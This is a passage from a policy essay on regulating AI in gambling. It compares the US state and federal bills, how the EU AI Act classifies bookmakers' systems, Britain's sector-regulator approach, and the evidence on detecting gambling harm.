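The SAFE Bet Act and the Illinois bill also have a wording problem, because they forbid companies to use AI to "create" an offer. In the uplift model of the worked example, staff could write one £5 offer and the software would only choose who receives it. A company's lawyers could argue that the software had created nothing, and that an offer to 50 heavy losers does not target "a specific individual". A court might well reject both arguments because the legislators' aim is plain, but the company would be able to keep sending bonuses for some years before the ruling. The New York drafts are better because they forbid using AI to *offer* a personalised promotion, which more naturally includes choosing the recipient.

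The ban on creating gambling products is even vaguer. Bookmakers use statistical models to set odds and update them as news comes in. If each change in odds creates a new product, the clause could cover much of an ordinary betting site. If not, a company could avoid the ban by having an employee write the template "the next pitch will be a strike" and letting software choose the batter, the odds and when to offer the bet.

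A legislator who wanted to avoid these disputes could borrow another part of the SAFE Bet Act, which bans compensation connected to a customer's deposits, bets or losses. The ban would apply equally to a neural network, a regression and a manager. This part needs work too, because one paragraph allows rewards worth up to five dollars based on how much a customer gambles, while the next, under a heading about VIP programmes, forbids compensation "in any form" for the same thing.

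### Whether a tracking ban disables harm detection

The SAFE Bet Act's tracking clause has the same flaw as the Illinois one. Taken literally, it would ban an AI version of C that looked at bets, which nobody in the debate seems to want. A judge might read "track" as "track for marketing purposes", but a compliance department would be taking a risk if it relied on that, and a company that earns money from heavy losers would have an excuse for doing less.

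The damage would be limited, because simple arithmetic is not AI on most readings. The SAFE Bet Act requires companies to check whether customers can afford their betting before they bet more than $1,000 in a day or $10,000 in 30 days, which means adding up each person's bets. The New York triggers also need only counting. Only two of the eleven count bets. One is staking more than $1 million in 90 days, and the other is placing more bets than in the previous session at least twice in a week. The rest use deposits, withdrawals, balances, time logged in and the customer's use of the safety tools. Even a machine-learning version of C could use most of those signals without tracking bets.

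That is also the weakness of the ban, because if C can work from deposits and logins, A can too. A model could infer that a customer who deposits three times in one night is probably chasing his losses, and the tracking clause would not stop the company from building such a model. Only the ban on targeted offers would then limit how the company used it.

A tracking ban would prevent software from combining weak signals. Someone who places one bet on Monday, two on Tuesday and three on Wednesday meets one of the New York triggers, though he may have spent only $6. Someone else may be in serious trouble depositing $1,000 a day without setting off either of the triggers for large deposits. A model that considered betting alongside other data might tell them apart, though it is unclear how accurately. The ban would also hinder software that looks for match-fixing, which works by tracking who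 bet on what. The SAFE Bet Act provides for reports of suspicious bets but does not exempt the tools that might find them.

Connecticut's committee version fixed this with a five-word exception, but under that exception a company could build a model to find problem gamblers and then let its marketing department see the scores. New York's drafts address that problem more directly by stopping direct advertising to anyone on the at-risk list. A tracking ban with an exception would need a similar limit on how the company may use the results.

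### Federal attempts to block state AI laws

Federal efforts to block state AI laws in general also threaten state rules of this kind. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the provision. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told officials to draft a federal law that would override them.

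The House provision would have made the AI clauses in the Illinois and New York gambling measures unenforceable for a decade, because it covered state laws that restrict AI systems sold or used across state lines and had no exception for gambling. It also covered "automated decision systems", defined broadly enough to include statistical scoring, so a company might have used it to resist a rule requiring it to flag at-risk customers.

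But the provision exempted general laws that treated AI and other systems the same way. A state would have had a good argument for keeping a ban on all personalised betting offers, but almost no argument for keeping a ban on only AI-made ones.

The executive order is weaker because a president cannot cancel a state law by order. The task force would have to persuade a court that a particular rule conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, for example by placing an unfair burden on trade between states. Gambling rules look like an unattractive target because states have long regulated betting and license every company involved, and because the order is mainly aimed at laws that interfere with how developers build AI models and what those models output. Free-speech challenges from gambling companies seem a more immediate threat to a ban on offers.

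A new federal statute could override state limits on gambling companies' AI despite *Murphy*, which stops Congress from giving orders to state legislatures but leaves it free to give companies a right to use AI that state law cannot take away. The order asked officials to leave room for state laws on child safety, data centres and the state's own use of AI. An age check like D might fit under child safety. A ban on personalised bonuses for adults would not fit any of these categories, so states that want to keep one would need Congress to add gambling to the list, or would have to write the ban without mentioning AI.

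## The case for one set of rules: how the EU AI Act sorts AI systems

The American measures single out gambling companies. The EU's AI Act instead covers AI in nearly every industry and has no rules specific to gambling.

Supporters of a horizontal regime like this argue that harm depends on what people do with a system, and that the company's line of business is a poor guide to it. The vendor's promotion software could exploit a supermarket's alcoholic customer as easily as a bookmaker's compulsive gambler, and supporters see no reason to protect the supermarket's customer less. Similarly, an applicant whom system E rejects unfairly loses a job whoever the employer is.

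The Act also gives companies one rulebook. If each of the EU's 27 member states wrote separate AI rules for each of the vendor's three industries, the vendor could face 81 sets of rules. That is an extreme case, but avoiding this sort of patchwork was a main reason for the Act, which EU legislators based largely on their power to harmonise the single market.

A horizontal law also leaves fewer gaps. A list of harmful industries goes out of date when somebody invents a product that works like gambling but is legally something else. The SAFE Bet Act, for example, probably misses prediction markets. Under a horizontal law, nobody has to decide whether a prediction market is gambling before the AI rules apply to it.

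These arguments are stronger for some of the betting company's systems than for others. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act last summer, lists the risks that the Act's high-risk requirements address: bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, weak security and a lack of transparency. Most of these are defects, and a defective hiring tool does similar damage in any industry. But system A, the bonus picker, is worrying because it works well. If the harm comes from the owner's incentives, fixing the tool does not help much, and the case for treating every owner alike is weaker.

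### Four levels

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) set out four levels of risk. A company can classify a system by checking them from highest to lowest.

1. Article 5 bans a short list of practices, such as scraping faces from the internet to build a recognition database. Nobody may sell or use a system for these in the EU.
2. Article 6 makes a system high-risk by one of two routes. The first is for AI in products that fall under the safety laws in Annex I, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, if the AI affects safety and the product needs an outside assessment. The second is for the uses listed in Annex III.
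3. Article 50 requires disclosure. Chatbots must let people know that they are talking to a machine, for example, and generated images and text must carry a machine-readable mark.
4. Everything else is almost unregulated by the Act, though companies may adopt voluntary codes.

A system can be on two levels at once, so people using a high-risk chatbot must also be told that it is an AI. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its training data, document how it works, and make it accurate and open to human oversight. The deployer has lighter duties, which include following the provider's instructions and assigning a competent person to oversee the system.

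The eight areas in Annex III are biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. None covers gambling, alcohol or tobacco. Marketing appears only in the recruitment entry, which includes targeted job advertisements, so a system can be high-risk for targeting job adverts but not for targeting betting adverts.

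Some of these areas look more like industries than uses, since only police forces do policing. Someone who wants stricter rules for gambling could fairly point out that the Act already gives some sectors more scrutiny than others. But within each area Annex III lists particular tasks, such as assessing the reliability of evidence, and a police force's spell-checker is not among them. The tier is still based on use, though its drafters considered who would be using the systems.

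### The five systems under the Act

| System | Banned by Article 5? | High-risk? | Disclosure duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: personalised bonuses | Only if it manipulates or exploits people and significant harm is likely | No | Only if a chatbot or generative AI produces the message |
| B: bets during a match | Same as A | No | Same as A |
| C: harm detection | Very unlikely | No | No |
| D: age check from a face | No | Possibly | Possibly |
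| E: screens job applicants | No | Yes | No, but high-risk duties include telling applicants |

E is the easy case. Annex III lists recruitment as a high-risk use. Article 6 exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, but not those that profile people, and a program that ranks applicants almost certainly does.

D's classification depends on how regulators read the entry on biometrics. The entry covers systems that sort people by protected characteristics, which include age under EU discrimination law. But it excludes systems that only confirm a person's identity, and the Act's definition of biometric categorisation has the exception for ancillary features described earlier. A company might avoid the question by matching the customer's face to an identity card and reading the date of birth from the card.

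C is not high-risk even if it can suspend a customer's account, because betting is not an essential service. The Act therefore does not impose accuracy and human oversight requirements on it, though they would be useful. In *Banned AI*, an article on the Act for gambling companies, the lawyer Ian Gauci argues that a company may break Article 5's ban on "social scoring" if it uses hidden risk scores to delay withdrawals or restrict accounts. The ban applies when a score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment out of proportion to the behaviour. Slowing a customer's withdrawals because he is profitable might meet one of these conditions, but pausing his account because he is chasing losses does not.

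A and B are not on the high-risk list, which leads to slightly absurd results. If the company uses generative AI to write A's bonus email, the text must carry a machine-readable mark, but choosing to send it to a compulsive gambler triggers no duty unless Article 5 bans it. So the Act's treatment of the systems that worry American lawmakers most depends almost entirely on Article 5.

### Exploiting a vulnerability

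Article 5(1)(b) bans the exploitation of vulnerable people. Four conditions must all hold:

- somebody sells, supplies or uses an AI system
- the system exploits a vulnerability that is due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation"
- this has the aim or the effect of materially distorting the person's behaviour
- the distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to

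The company doesn't have to intend any of this, since the effect is enough. The second condition is the obstacle for a compulsive gambler, because its list of vulnerabilities is closed and the Commission excludes people who are vulnerable for any other reason. A draft quoted in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) also included "known or predicted personality traits" and "physical or mental ability". A score that predicts who will chase losses is much closer to a predicted personality trait than to anything on the final list.

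A gambler's lawyer would have to fit addiction under one of the remaining headings. The age heading covers children and older people whose judgement has declined, but most compulsive gamblers are neither.

Disability is more promising. The Act borrows a definition that covers long-term mental impairments which, together with other barriers, hinder someone's full participation in society. Gambling disorder is a recognised psychiatric diagnosis, and people with severe cases can lose their jobs and families. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice held in an employment case that obesity is not a disability in itself but can amount to one if its effects are lasting and serious enough. A court could treat gambling disorder the same way, but legislators elsewhere have been reluctant to do so, and the Americans with Disabilities Act expressly excludes compulsive gambling. Even if the argument succeeded,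 it would probably cover only the worst cases.

The category of social or economic situation covers people in extreme poverty, and the Commission adds that temporary circumstances such as over-indebtedness may count. Its example is an algorithm that targets desperate people in poor postcodes with adverts for predatory financial products. Sending a free bet to someone with unpayable debts is very similar. The paragraph may therefore protect a gambler who has run up large debts but not one who is still spending his savings.

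The Act's preamble connects vulnerability with dependency in places, according to a commentary on vulnerability in the Act published by Oxford University Press (2024). The examples are people who rely on public benefits and migrants waiting for an official decision. Both groups depend on an institution, and it is hard to extend that idea to dependency on a product.

Proving that a system targeted one of the listed groups is difficult too. Gauci thinks companies take a legal risk if their models infer financial distress from signs such as an outdated smartphone, late-night betting or irregular deposits, and then push risky bets. The Commission, however, says that the paragraph does not cover targeting by general variables such as phone brand and model, because these do not single out a vulnerable group. A model that combined the phone with irregular deposits and missed payments would fall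 somewhere between the two positions. The Commission also says that accidental bias against poor people does not automatically count as exploiting them, but that it does if the company knows the system discriminates unlawfully and is likely to cause serious harm, and does nothing. By analogy, a bookmaker that runs C would find it harder to claim it did not know whom A was targeting.

### Manipulating anyone

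Article 5(1)(a) protects everybody, whatever their age or finances, but it bans only systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must noticeably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to one they would not otherwise have made. Significant harm must again follow or be reasonably likely. The Commission accepts that exploiting the weaknesses of groups missing from the closed list may fall under this paragraph, which makes it the better route to protection for most gamblers.

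In the worked example, the £5 offer leads, on average, five of the 50 heavy losers to deposit when they otherwise would not have. Nobody can tell which five they are, but the Commission asks only for a plausible causal link, so the regulator could probably show that the offers changed decisions. Each of them loses £2,000, which would be significant harm for many people. The regulator's main difficulty would be the technique, because an openly described £5 bonus looks like an ordinary promotion.

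The Commission describes manipulative techniques as ones that undermine a person's free choice, often by exploiting psychological weaknesses, and it includes cases where people know that someone is trying to influence them but cannot resist. A free bet sent to someone who is trying to quit gambling fits that description fairly well. The Commission also says that an informed decision requires people to understand, among other things, how the AI system may affect their behaviour. The customer knows what a free bet is for, but not that the company chose him because he was likely to lose.

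The Act's preamble says that common and legitimate commercial practices, including advertising, are not manipulative in themselves. The Commission distinguishes manipulation from "lawful persuasion", which is open about its methods, gives accurate information and respects people's choices. Complying with other laws counts in a company's favour, as when a licensed bookmaker follows its gambling regulator's rules on bonuses. The Commission also wants regulators to read the prohibitions narrowly because the fines are high.

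One of its examples of manipulation is still uncomfortably close to A. A company secretly reads consumers' emotions to offer them products at higher prices when they are most likely to buy. A bonus picker that predicted the hour when a customer was most likely to give in would do much the same, except that it would offer a discount. I'm therefore not confident about where a court would draw the line, but a plain bonus for heavy losers is probably lawful, and an offer secretly timed to a moment of weakness looks much riskier.

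One of the Commission's examples of a banned system is a children's game that studies each child's behaviour and creates personalised, unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. The example is in the paragraph on vulnerable groups and depends on the players being children, although slot machines also pay out unpredictably and an AI system could personalise the pattern for adults. For adults, the Commission mentions addictive design mainly as a cause of psychological harm, and its discussion of the two bans never names gambling.

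Gauci reads the Act more broadly. He treats slot machines that time "near miss" animations to a player's fatigue, and chatbots that press for deposits when a player sounds low, as clear breaches. He may well be right about these, since both secretly adapt to a person's state of mind. But his test of whether a company tailors experiences "based on vulnerability signals" goes beyond the closed list, and a company could challenge it.

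### Enforcement so far

The bans have applied since February 2025, and no regulator appears to have fined anyone under Article 5. In October 2026, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the rules' first enforcement test as a matter involving AI laboratories, unrelated to bookmakers' promotions.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, so a bookmaker with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €140 million. Anybody can complain to the national authority that enforces the Act, so a gambling charity could bring a test case without waiting for an inspector to act.

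National governments were slow to start, which explains part of the silence. They had until August 2025 to name their authorities, and the Parliament and Council cited delays in setting these up as a reason for amending the Act. The Commission gained its own enforcement powers in August 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), but these apply to providers of general-purpose AI models. The national authority would normally oversee a bookmaker's own bonus software.

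### What critics want changed

Przemysław Pałka, a law professor at the Jagiellonian University in Poland, thinks the Act neglects mental health. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in the Shadow of Mental Health* summarises his argument. Advertising, content moderation and price discrimination affect huge numbers of consumers but are not on the high-risk list. The Act refers to psychological harm without defining it, so companies can choose a convenient definition. He would prefer a standard based on good mental health, which would let regulators act against addictive designs before anyone developed a disorder.

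Pałka's objection that a company was liable only if it had actually caused harm no longer applies, because under the final text reasonably likely harm is enough. The Commission has also listed factors for judging whether harm is significant, such as its severity, its duration and the vulnerability of the people affected. Pałka's point about advertising still holds. His alternative standard seems too broad, because it counts anything that reduces people's ability to cope with stress or work productively, which would include plenty of office software.

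Adding advertising to the high-risk list is more practical, and Pałka suggests that too. It would not stop A, since high-risk systems are legal. But the provider would have to assess risks to customers' health and keep records, and a regulator could use those records to bring a case under Article 5. The drawback is that every supermarket's coupon software might need the same paperwork.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, urged the Commission to treat behavioural advertising as prohibited manipulation and to ban recommender systems that exploit vulnerabilities, in *Submission on the Prohibitions under the EU AI Act* (Shrishak, 2024). The Council's investigation of advertising systems had found codes that labelled people with terms such as "gambling", "personal debt" and "bankruptcy". The submission also said that the gambling industry uses these systems to lure addicts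 with money troubles back to betting, but it gives no evidence for this beyond a list of companies whose systems are involved.

Two months later the Commission published its guidelines and took the opposite view of advertising. It considers personalised adverts acceptable unless they use one of the banned techniques, and holds that data protection and consumer law reduce the remaining risk. The Digital Services Act already restricts manipulative design on online platforms, and the Commission plans a Digital Fairness Act that may go further. That is a reasonable answer to a proposed ban on all behavioural advertising. It is less satisfying for the narrower complaint, because a code that marks someone as a gambler in debt is useful to a bookmaker precisely because that person is vulnerable, and Article 5(1)(b) exists to protect vulnerable people from exploitation.

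### How gambling could join the list

The Commission can add uses to Annex III without a new law. Under Article 7 it adopts a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The new use must be at least as risky as those already listed and belong to one of the eight existing areas. Betting offers don't belong to any of them. The nearest area is essential services, but it would be odd to describe betting as essential.

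Adding gambling or marketing to Annex III would therefore require an amending law. Article 112 requires the Commission to review Annex III and the Article 5 bans every year. The Commission must also report by August 2028, and every four years after that, on whether Annex III needs new areas.

Other broad AI laws have similar lists. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, puts extra duties on "high-impact" AI in fields such as energy, health care, hiring and lending. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, covers "consequential decisions" about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and insurance. Neither list includes gambling, alcohol or tobacco. The Korean government can add fields by decree, which is easier than amending an EU law. Colorado's governor signed the law with reservations and asked legislators to revise it, so the 2024 list may not be final.

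### The 2026 amendment

The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, mostly gives companies more time, because the technical standards they needed were late. Duties for high-risk systems in Annex III were due to start in August 2026 and will now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products under Annex I will start on 2 August 2028. A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, so a bookmaker that buys system E in 2027 might use it for years without the provider having to meet the new requirements.

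The regulation also bans AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. These bans took effect on 2 December 2026 (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) dates the original proposal to 17 November 2025, so the whole process took less than eight months. That suggests legislators can extend Article 5 quickly when they agree that a practice is intolerable, though a ban on gambling offers would be more contentious.

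The wording of the new bans is still a useful model. A provider breaks the rule if its system is meant to make such images, or if it can foreseeably do so and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system to make them. A similar ban on exploiting people with gambling problems could require the promotion vendor to build in a way to exclude them, and hold the bookmaker responsible if it targeted them anyway.

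Legislators also made a late change to how the Act treats machinery. Titles in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) show that the Commission had proposed to amend only the AI Act and an aviation law. Negotiators expected a deal in late April, but a disagreement over Annex I delayed it, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The final regulation moved machinery from one part of that annex to another, so AI in machines will no longer come directly under most of the Act's high-risk duties. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law that apply by 2 August 2028.

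The change weakens the claim that companies get one rulebook. A manufacturer of lifts and industrial robots will have to follow the AI Act for the lifts and the machinery law for the robots. Other industries may ask for the same treatment, and the Commission already has to specify by August 2027 where existing product laws offer enough protection to replace some of the Act's duties. The Act never applied in the same way to every industry, since cars and aircraft have had a similar arrangement from the start.

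But the machinery change is weak support for an industry tier. The Parliament and Council justified the change by the overlap between two sets of safety rules, and they required the machinery law to give protection consistent with the Act's. They did not rank factories as more or less harmful than other businesses. Machinery also had an EU-wide safety law that could take over, while gambling has none because each member state licenses and supervises it separately. A government that wanted AI rules for bookmakers would have to turn to its own gambling regulator and find out how far EU law lets it go beyond the common rules.

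## The case for leaving AI to each industry's existing regulator

Britain has no general AI law, and no statute ranks industries by how harmful they are. It expects existing regulators to apply their industries' current laws to whatever AI the companies use. The Gambling Commission regulates bookmakers and the Financial Conduct Authority regulates lenders, while the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law against anyone who handles personal data.

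*Global AI Governance Law and Policy*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, traces the idea to 2018 and quotes the official view that "existing sector-specific regulators are best placed" to judge what their industries need. Three good arguments support this view.

One argument for existing regulators is that they already know their industries. Someone who has inspected bookmakers for years knows that a customer who keeps cancelling withdrawals probably has a gambling problem. A national AI office would have to learn this, along with equivalent facts about medical devices and mortgages.

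Regulators of licensed industries also have strong powers over companies. A bookmaker cannot trade in Britain without a licence, so the Gambling Commission can fine it, attach conditions to its licence or close it down. This system produced the £188 million in penalties that came before some operators pulled back from their heaviest customers. Britain had no policy on AI in gambling at the time.

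Finally, a regulator can write rules about results. For example, a rule that operators must notice customers in trouble applies whatever technology they use, so it avoids the disputes that the American bills invite over what counts as AI.

### Where British policy stands

The UK's Conservative government proposed this approach in a white paper in March 2023 and expected regulators to use their enforcement powers on AI, according to Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK*. Labour kept the structure after winning power in 2024 but shifted the emphasis towards growth. A private member's bill to create an AI Authority got no further than its first reading in the House of Lords in 2025. In May 2026 the government announced a bill that would let it temporarily relax existing rules so that companies can test new products, according to RPC's *UK AI regulation*.

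Pressure for a new law has grown since. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called the existing law "patchy and confused" and asked for an AI bill and a new regulator. The committee wants to ban the most dangerous uses and regulate the rest by risk, which would bring Britain close to the EU's model. A government spokesperson conceded the same month that ministers should not assume the existing framework "will always be sufficient", according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026).

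So far ministers have concentrated on the most powerful models. AI minister Kanishka Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" in an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported that the government then proposed a clause in a cyber security bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. None of this would change the rules for a bookmaker's bonus software, which the Gambling Commission and the ICO still regulate.

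### The duty to notice harm

The Commission already makes something like system C, the harm detector, compulsory. Under the licence rule in the Gambling Commission's *Remote customer interaction*, online operators must monitor at least seven kinds of indicator:

- how much a customer spends
- the pattern of that spending
- time spent gambling
- gambling behaviour
- contact that the customer starts
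- use of tools such as deposit limits
- signs from the account itself

They must flag signs of harm early enough for staff to step in, and they remain responsible if another company supplies the software.

Under the Gambling Commission's *Customer interaction guidance* (2023), an operator must use automated processes to act on strong signs of harm. It must also stop marketing to the customer and block new bonuses, according to a paragraph quoted by the gambling law firm Harris Hagan. The automated process therefore has to control the system that picks bonuses. Customers can contest an automated decision, and Harris Hagan reports that the Commission requires a manual review only when they do.

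This is a better design than a ban on AI tracking, because it requires the protective use and restricts the harmful one. But the operator decides, through its own processes, what counts as a strong indicator. New York's fixed triggers for at-risk bettors would take away much of that choice.

The Commission's new standards for gaming machines in casinos, betting shops and similar premises avoid the problem because they don't try to predict who is vulnerable. Evans (2026) reports in *Personal limits to be mandatory in new gaming machine standards* that players will have to set limits on time and losses before they start, or accept defaults of 20 minutes and £150. They can choose at most 60 minutes and £450. The standards also require alerts to staff, and will apply to new machines in stages between March 2027 and October 2028. Limits that apply to everybody produce no false alarms, although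 £150 in 20 minutes is still a lot of money for someone on a low income.

### How accurate the models are

To test a harm-detection model, researchers need to know which customers have a gambling problem. Some use self-exclusion as a stand-in, which misses everyone who never asked for help. Murch, Kairouz and colleagues used a better measure in a 2023 study of 9,145 customers of Quebec's state-owned gambling site. The customers filled in a standard questionnaire about gambling problems and released a year of account data, and the researchers trained several kinds of model to predict the questionnaire results from that data.

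Given one customer at moderate or high risk and one at lower risk, the best model scored the first higher about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. For the highest-risk group alone, the figure was about 83%. These are decent results, but the customers were volunteers on a single site, and the model identified problems from the past year instead of predicting future ones. Bookmakers rarely publish error rates for the models they use.

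A score of 83% is less impressive than it sounds, because most customers don't have a serious problem. Suppose a bookmaker has 100,000 customers, 3,000 of them with a serious problem, and a model about as good as the one in Quebec. The bookmaker has to choose how high a customer's score must be before the model flags them. The table shows a loose and a strict setting, assuming that scores for customers with and without a serious problem follow bell curves of the same width.

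| Setting | Problem gamblers flagged | Problem gamblers missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 2,250 | 750 | 24,250 | 8% |
| Strict | 720 | 2,280 | 1,940 | 27% |

The loose setting flags more than a quarter of all customers, and 92% of those flags are wrong. The strict setting bothers fewer customers but misses three-quarters of the people it is meant to find. A better model would improve results at both settings, whereas moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

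The right setting depends on what the company does when it flags a customer. If it only stops sending bonuses, a false alarm does the customer little harm, so the loose setting seems sensible. If it suspends the account, wrongly suspending 24,250 customers would be intolerable. But the bookmaker has reason to prefer the strict setting even for bonuses, because heavy losers are its most profitable targets. If it can define "strong indicators" for itself, it can choose the strict setting and still comply with the rule. That seems a more serious weakness than the model's accuracy, and the Commission could fix it by setting a minimum standard for detection.

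### Whether intervening reduces losses

Finding people is only useful if the company then does something that helps. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial that Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues published in 2019. It split about 3,000 customers of Norsk Tipping, Norway's state-owned gambling company, into three equal groups, all drawn from the top 0.5% of spenders. One group was due a phone call about their spending, another was due a letter, and the third was not contacted. Over the next 12 weeks, expected losses (the amount staked multiplied by the company's margin) fell by 29% in the phone group, 15% in the letter group and 3% in the group that was not contacted.

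So a conversation can reduce gambling substantially. However, the researchers chose people by how much they spent, without a model of who was at risk, and some may have moved their betting to other companies. Calls are also expensive, and a bookmaker on the loose setting would have to ring 26,500 people, most of whom would not be at risk.

The *Customer Interaction Repository Report*, from the Canadian research organisation GREO, describes the stronger duties British gambling operators have had since October 2019 to check whether their contacts with customers help. But the operators do this checking themselves, and they have little reason to run a trial that might show they should be calling more customers.

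### RTM v Bonne Terre

A licence rule lets the regulator punish a bookmaker, but it does not normally give a customer his money back. A man known as RTM, who described himself as a "recovering online gambling addict", tried to get compensation through data protection law instead (UK Human Rights Blog, 2025). Between 2017 and about the end of 2018 he gambled with Sky Betting and Gaming, whose operators include Bonne Terre. He argued that it had put cookies on his devices and processed his data unlawfully, and that its targeted marketing had made him gamble and lose more.

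In January 2025 the High Court ruled for RTM on liability. He had taken deliberate steps that indicated consent, but the judge held that consent also depended on his actual state of mind, or at least on whether his choice was fully autonomous. Because of his gambling problem, he had not consented freely enough, so everything the company had done with his data was unlawful. Under that ruling, any business that relied on consent would have had to worry about each customer's state of mind.

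On 21 April 2026 the Court of Appeal overturned that decision in *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026), holding that the test for consent is objective. A company must show that the customer clearly indicated agreement, and that this indication was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The customer's vulnerability does not matter, although his legal capacity does, as SCL's *Court of Appeal clarifies consent standard in gambling advertising case* explains. The court went further than the company had asked. It rejected the argument, made by both the company and the ICO, that a bookmaker's knowledge of a customer's gambling problem was relevant to consent.

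The court also found that the trial judge was not entitled to conclude that the company had used cookies to send RTM personalised marketing, and that she was wrong to treat its profiling as necessarily unlawful. It sent the case back to the High Court, so RTM's claim is still undecided. A fairness argument may survive, since *Court of Appeal clears the water for gambling marketers*, published by IMGL, an association of gambling lawyers, presents the judgment as a warning about how companies process vulnerable people's data.

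The case gives some support to the regulator-led approach. Data protection law treats a bookmaker's customer like a shoe shop's, and on consent it now ignores addiction even when the company knows about it. The Commission's rule, by contrast, requires the company to look for addiction and stop marketing when it finds strong signs. But the events in the case predate the Commission's current rules, and someone in RTM's position today would still depend on the Commission to enforce them.

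### Malta and the risk of capture

The approach works only if the regulator is willing to be strict. In Malta, which licenses many of Europe's online gambling companies, the Malta Gaming Authority and the digital innovation agency launched a voluntary AI charter for operators on 17 September 2026. The charter covers uses such as player protection (Tupikova, 2026, *Malta's Regulator Publishes a Voluntary AI Charter for Gaming Operators*). It stresses human oversight and recommends that operators check their suppliers (Evans, 2026, *Malta’s AI guidance flags human oversight alongside gambling innovation*).

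Malta's AI Gaming Charter is voluntary. Focus Gaming News' *Malta gambling regulator launches consultation on AI Gaming Charter* reports that the regulator stressed this during the consultation. The EU's AI Act and data protection law still apply to operators that ignore the charter. The regulator could have issued binding rules instead, since its directives bind licensees, according to Chambers and Partners' *Gaming Law 2025* (2025).

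Gibraltar, another base for online bookmakers, is considering firmer rules. Its draft standards would require a named person to be accountable for AI, let humans override decisions that affect customers, and hold operators responsible for tools they buy from suppliers (Bjoerck, 2026, *Gibraltar draft rules would make operators answer for AI decisions*).

Malta's charter may show a regulator learning how the technology works, or it may be a case of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. Legal Netlink Alliance's *Malta Sets the Pace* quotes the regulator's chief executive, Charles Mizzi, as saying that working with the industry allows "regulatory expectations to evolve in step with real-world practice", which fits either reading.

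The stronger evidence of a country protecting its industry is a Maltese law on foreign court judgments against its gambling companies. GVZH Advocates' *iGaming Law* reports that the European Commission sent Malta a formal notice about the law in June 2025, although the regulator denies that it gives operators immunity. Malta's parliament passed the law, and a national AI office would answer to the same politicians. Britain's penalties also show that a specialist regulator can be tough. Capture is therefore a stronger reason to make the rules binding and the results public than to move the job to a general AI regulator.

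### Companies that no regulator licenses

The Gambling Commission is close to a best case for this approach. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, sees merit in the approach, but its paper *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* says many British regulators lack the resources, powers or technical expertise to oversee AI. Discrimination law covers System E, the hiring tool, for example, but nobody licenses employers, and a rejected applicant would usually have to bring a claim without seeing how the software ranked people. The Joint Committee on Human Rights also objects that AI developers can push liability onto the companies that use their systems. This objection seems right for E, because an employer may be unable to detect its faults, but less so for A, because the bookmaker decides whom to target.

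Alcohol is the harder case for those concerned about addiction, because Britain has no national alcohol regulator to supervise a brewery's marketing. Local councils license pubs and shops, but most supervision of marketing falls to the Advertising Standards Authority, funded by a levy on advertisers, and the Portman Group, funded by drinks companies. Their codes deal mainly with what advertisements and packaging show and whether they appeal to children. A brewery's app that sent discounts to its heaviest drinkers could comply with most of those codes.

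Gambling advertising is also self-regulated, but gambling operators need a licence. The advertising industry's code-writing body used an AI monitoring system to check for gambling ads that might appeal to under-18s, and could refer offenders to the Gambling Commission, according to Digital Watch Observatory's *UK regulator launches AI-assisted review of gambling advertising*. No comparable national body could take away the brewery's right to trade.

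So Britain treats industries differently even though no AI statute ranks them. Bookmakers have strict duties and breweries have light ones because Parliament created a Gambling Commission but no equivalent for alcohol. That might be the right result, but nobody reached it by comparing the harms of the two industries.

The same customer may also deal with companies under different regulators. A man might lose his savings with a bookmaker, borrow from an online lender and start drinking more. The Gambling Commission can inspect the bookmaker and the Financial Conduct Authority can inspect the lender, but neither supervises the data broker that labels him a gambler in debt or the supermarket whose app offers him cheap whisky. Only regulators with powers over every industry could oversee all four companies. The ICO is one, but the consent rules it now enforces take no account of his vulnerability.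 The Competition and Markets Authority is another, and the consumer law it enforces already forbids some ways of exploiting vulnerable customers, whatever the company sells.

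## The case for regulating addictive design in any industry

The fourth camp wants rules to target addictive design techniques, whichever industry uses them. In its view, unpredictable rewards keep people playing in much the same way on a slot machine and in a phone game, and a discount sent when someone is most vulnerable does harm whether it comes from a casino or a clothes shop. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, trace these designs to business models that profit from engagement. This extends the revenue argument against bookmakers to every company that earns money from people's attention.

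Like a horizontal law, a rule about technique would also cover products that are hard to classify, such as prediction markets.

### Which techniques a rule can describe

"Addictive design" is a loose term for features that lead people to use a service, or spend money on it, more than they meant to. Some of these features are much easier to define in a rule than others.

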